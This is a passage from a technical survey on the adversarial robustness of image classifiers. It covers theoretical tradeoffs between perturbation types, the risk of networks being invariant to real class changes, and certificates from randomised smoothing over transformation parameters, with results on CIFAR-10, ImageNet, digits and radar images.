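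Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. Each one barely predicts the label, but the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A classifier that uses this sum withstands an L1 perturbation of size 2, which changes the sum by at most 2, because the sum's magnitude is typically around 200. It fails under an L∞ perturbation of size 0.04, which can move every weak feature from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. A classifier that uses only x₀ withstands that L∞ perturbation, but an L1 perturbation of size 2 can flip x₀.

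Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's error rate, averaged over these L1 and L∞ attacks, is at least 50%, no better than guessing. The L1 attacker can flip the strong feature of an example labelled +1, and the L∞ attacker can shift the weak features of an example labelled −1. In both cases, the strong feature then favours −1 and the weak features favour +1. The two perturbed examples follow the same distribution, so a classifier can reduce its error on one only by increasing its error on the other.

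A second theorem replaces the L1 attack with small rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature to any of N positions among the weak ones. The average error is then at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49, so the bound may allow some robustness to both attacks.

These theorems apply even to an ideal observer, because the attacks remove the information that separates the two classes. Label-preserving perturbations of real photographs keep that information. If people can name the object under both faint noise and a small rotation, then some way of classifying the images resists both. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distributions are much simpler than real data, and suggest that networks fail because they learn superficial statistics that resemble these simple distributions. Their proofs do not cover fog, colour or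 compression.

In their experiments, the conflict was much milder than in the theorems. They trained the joint networks on whichever of two attacks raised the loss more, and tested on 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against L∞ noise classified 71.0% of images correctly under that noise, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between noise and a warp. Joint training raised the 8.7% to 65.7%. On handwritten digits, networks trained separately for each attack reached 91.4% under noise and 94.6% under warps, while the best joint network reached 83.8% against the worse of the two. The joint CIFAR-10 networks had 100% accuracy on their training data, so the difficulty was in generalizing robustness to new images. These limited gains are consistent with the ImageNet-UA result, where joint training on L∞ and L2 noise barely raised the score.

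Training on three kinds of noise at once failed more badly on digits, with an accuracy of about 50%. This was partly because the network had learned to discard pixel values below a threshold. Small changes to a dark pixel then had no effect on the loss, so the L1 and L2 searches had no gradient to follow. The network looked robust during training, but attacks that do not use gradients succeeded against it.

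Combining perturbations lowers accuracy further. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use a fraction of the permitted warp and the remaining fraction of the noise budget, which reduced the joint network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits. A compressed photograph of a foggy street also combines perturbations, so a network that withstands fog and compression separately may still fail on it.

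### Networks that miss a real change of class

A network can also be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) start from the mismatch between distance and human judgement that the rose hip photographs illustrated. A perturbation budget large enough to cover every harmless change can also include a change that turns the object into something else, and a network that is perfectly robust within that budget must then give the new object the original object's label.

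The argument applies to any distance with this flaw, including learned ones. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance without the flaw is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program could use such a distance to label any image correctly from its nearest labelled example.

Additive robustness is limited in how well it can cover other families of perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The change had an L2 norm of 19, about a third of the norm of darkening a typical photograph by 30%. An additive budget large enough to cover the darkening would therefore also require the network to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

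They measured the problem on handwritten digits, the only images for which networks already resisted large perturbations. An automated method searched for the nearest digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within an L∞ budget of 0.4. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand within the same budget. Forty people labelled the altered images. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

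One network was certified to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any noise up to 0.4. It gave 96% of the automated images their original label, but its labels matched the human ones on only 63% of those images and on 12% of the handmade images. The mathematics of the certificate is correct, but the assumption that noise of 0.4 preserves the label does not hold.

An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the automated images that people assigned to a new class, while five networks that were more robust agreed on 8% to 27%. This comparison used only 37 images, but agreement also fell as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger noise. They explain that digits in the data set are centred and clean, so a crude feature can predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even under noise of 0.4. Training with rotated and shifted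 digits improved agreement with people, though networks trained against large noise still did worse than an ordinary one.

The argument about budgets holds for any type of image, but the harm has been measured only on digits. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the conflict was not yet visible on ImageNet because networks resisted only very small perturbations. Non-additive families can have the same problem. For example, a network certified for darkening all the way to black has to classify a black image as some object.

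### Certificates from averaging over parameters

Randomised smoothing, a common way to certify large networks, runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. The usual version adds noise to the pixels and certifies a small L2 ball. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, draw random parameters of an operation instead. For brightness, let T_b(x) = x + b add the same number b to every pixel. The smoothed classifier works as follows:

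1. Draw many values β from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.
2. Run the network on each T_β(x).
3. Return the answer that comes up most often.

Suppose the network answers "whale" for a share p of the draws, and an attacker has already changed the brightness by b. Brightness changes add up, since T_β(T_b(x)) = T_(b+β)(x), so the attack only moves the centre of the Gaussian from 0 to b. In the worst case, all the network's errors lie on the side towards which the draws move. The share of "whale" answers is then

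Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |b|/τ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This share stays above one half, and the answer stays the same, as long as

|b| < τ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With τ = 0.2, a certificate for every b between −0.4 and 0.4 requires p to exceed 97.7%.

Smoothing with pixel noise could not certify a brightness change of 0.4, which has an L2 norm of about 155. Even if the network classified 99.9% of noisy copies correctly, certifying that distance would require noise with a standard deviation of about 50, on a scale where white is 1. Smoothing over the brightness parameter works because the attacker chooses only that one number.

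The exact value of p is unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it from 100,000 draws. Each certificate therefore holds with 99.9% confidence, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. The number of draws also limits the certified range to at most about 3.8τ, because the lower limit on p is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 answers agree.

The same proof covers any operation whose parameters add when it is applied twice. Gaussian blur qualifies if the parameter is the squared radius, since blurring by 3 pixels and then by 4 is the same as blurring once by 5. Contrast and brightness together need an additional step, because changing the contrast also rescales any earlier brightness change. The rule for brightness assumes that nothing clips the values at black or white, because a later brightness change can't restore clipped values.

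The table gives percentages for 500 ImageNet photographs. The certified column gives the share of images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certificate for the whole range. The other columns give accuracy under searches for harmful settings. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of the unaltered images correctly.

| Operation | Range | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
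|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | Radius up to 6 pixels | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Rotation (a warp) | ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling (a warp) | ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For brightness, the certified accuracy almost equaled the accuracy under attack, so hardly any images remained undecided. For contrast and brightness together, 7% of the images withstood the attacks but had no certificate. Smoothing did not help against the two warps, and under scaling the ordinary network was more accurate.

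### Interpolation and operations without a rule

Warps are harder to certify because they interpolate. Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it once by 30 degrees, since each rotation computes new pixel values by averaging old ones. The proof for brightness does not apply to warps because their parameters do not add exactly.

Li and colleagues return to pixel noise for these operations, but use it only to fill small gaps:

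1. Rotate the image by many closely spaced angles.
2. Calculate an upper bound M on the L2 distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest of these samples.
3. Use smoothing with pixel noise to certify a ball of radius R around each sample.
4. Certify the whole range if the answer is the same for every sample and every R exceeds M.

The second step needs a limit on how much the pixels can change per degree, which Li and colleagues derive from the image. On CIFAR-10 they used 556 angles, with up to 10,000 noisy copies of the image at each. One image could therefore take over five million runs of the network, although their program stops early when it can. Having to classify noisy images probably also explains the lower accuracies for warps.

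This method extends to any operation whose output pixels change continuously with its parameters, but it requires too much computation when there are many parameters. A grid with 556 values for each of two parameters has about 309,000 points, and a fog pattern has thousands of parameters.

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, address operations such as zoom blur and pixelation, for which two applications do not combine into one. They train a surrogate network to imitate the operation in the form

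T_θ(x) ≈ H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the parameters, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum into a picture. The addition inside the surrogate takes over the role that adding up played for brightness. Smoothing then draws random parameters and also adds random noise at the hidden layer where the two codes meet. If both kinds of noise are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the certified range is

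R = σ / (2M*) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ],

where p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the top answer and p_B an upper limit on that of the runner-up. M* is at least 1, and it grows with the mismatch between the way the surrogate encodes a change of parameters and the way it encodes the resulting change in the image.

The proof applies to the surrogate, and it carries over to real pixelation only if the surrogate is a close enough approximation. Hao and colleagues give an error bound and conclude from it that the difference is negligible in practice. M* is a maximum over all permitted settings, so a program that underestimates it will issue certificates that overstate the model's robustness.

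### Smoothing with generated views

Averaging over altered copies can also defend a classifier without a proof of robustness. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this to radar images of ten types of ground vehicle. Because radar images depend strongly on viewing direction, a diffusion model generates views of the same vehicle from several random directions. A classifier labels each view, and the majority vote is the prediction.

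In tests on 500 images, using ten views raised accuracy on clean images from 90.0% to 94.7%. Under the strongest noise from projected gradient descent, accuracy rose from 0% to 94.2%. Under an attack that imitates three extra radar reflections on the vehicle, it rose from 30.5% to 85.6%. Ordinary smoothing with very faint pixel noise did better on clean images (99.5%) but gave almost no protection against the stronger attacks.

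Brignac and colleagues prove no bound. In the proof for brightness, the attack shifts the random parameters by a known amount. In their defence, the random parameters control the direction of view, but the attacker changes the pixels that enter the generator, and no result limits how far the generated views can change in response. The attacks in their tests targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the defence could search through the generator and the classifier together, but they leave that test to future work.
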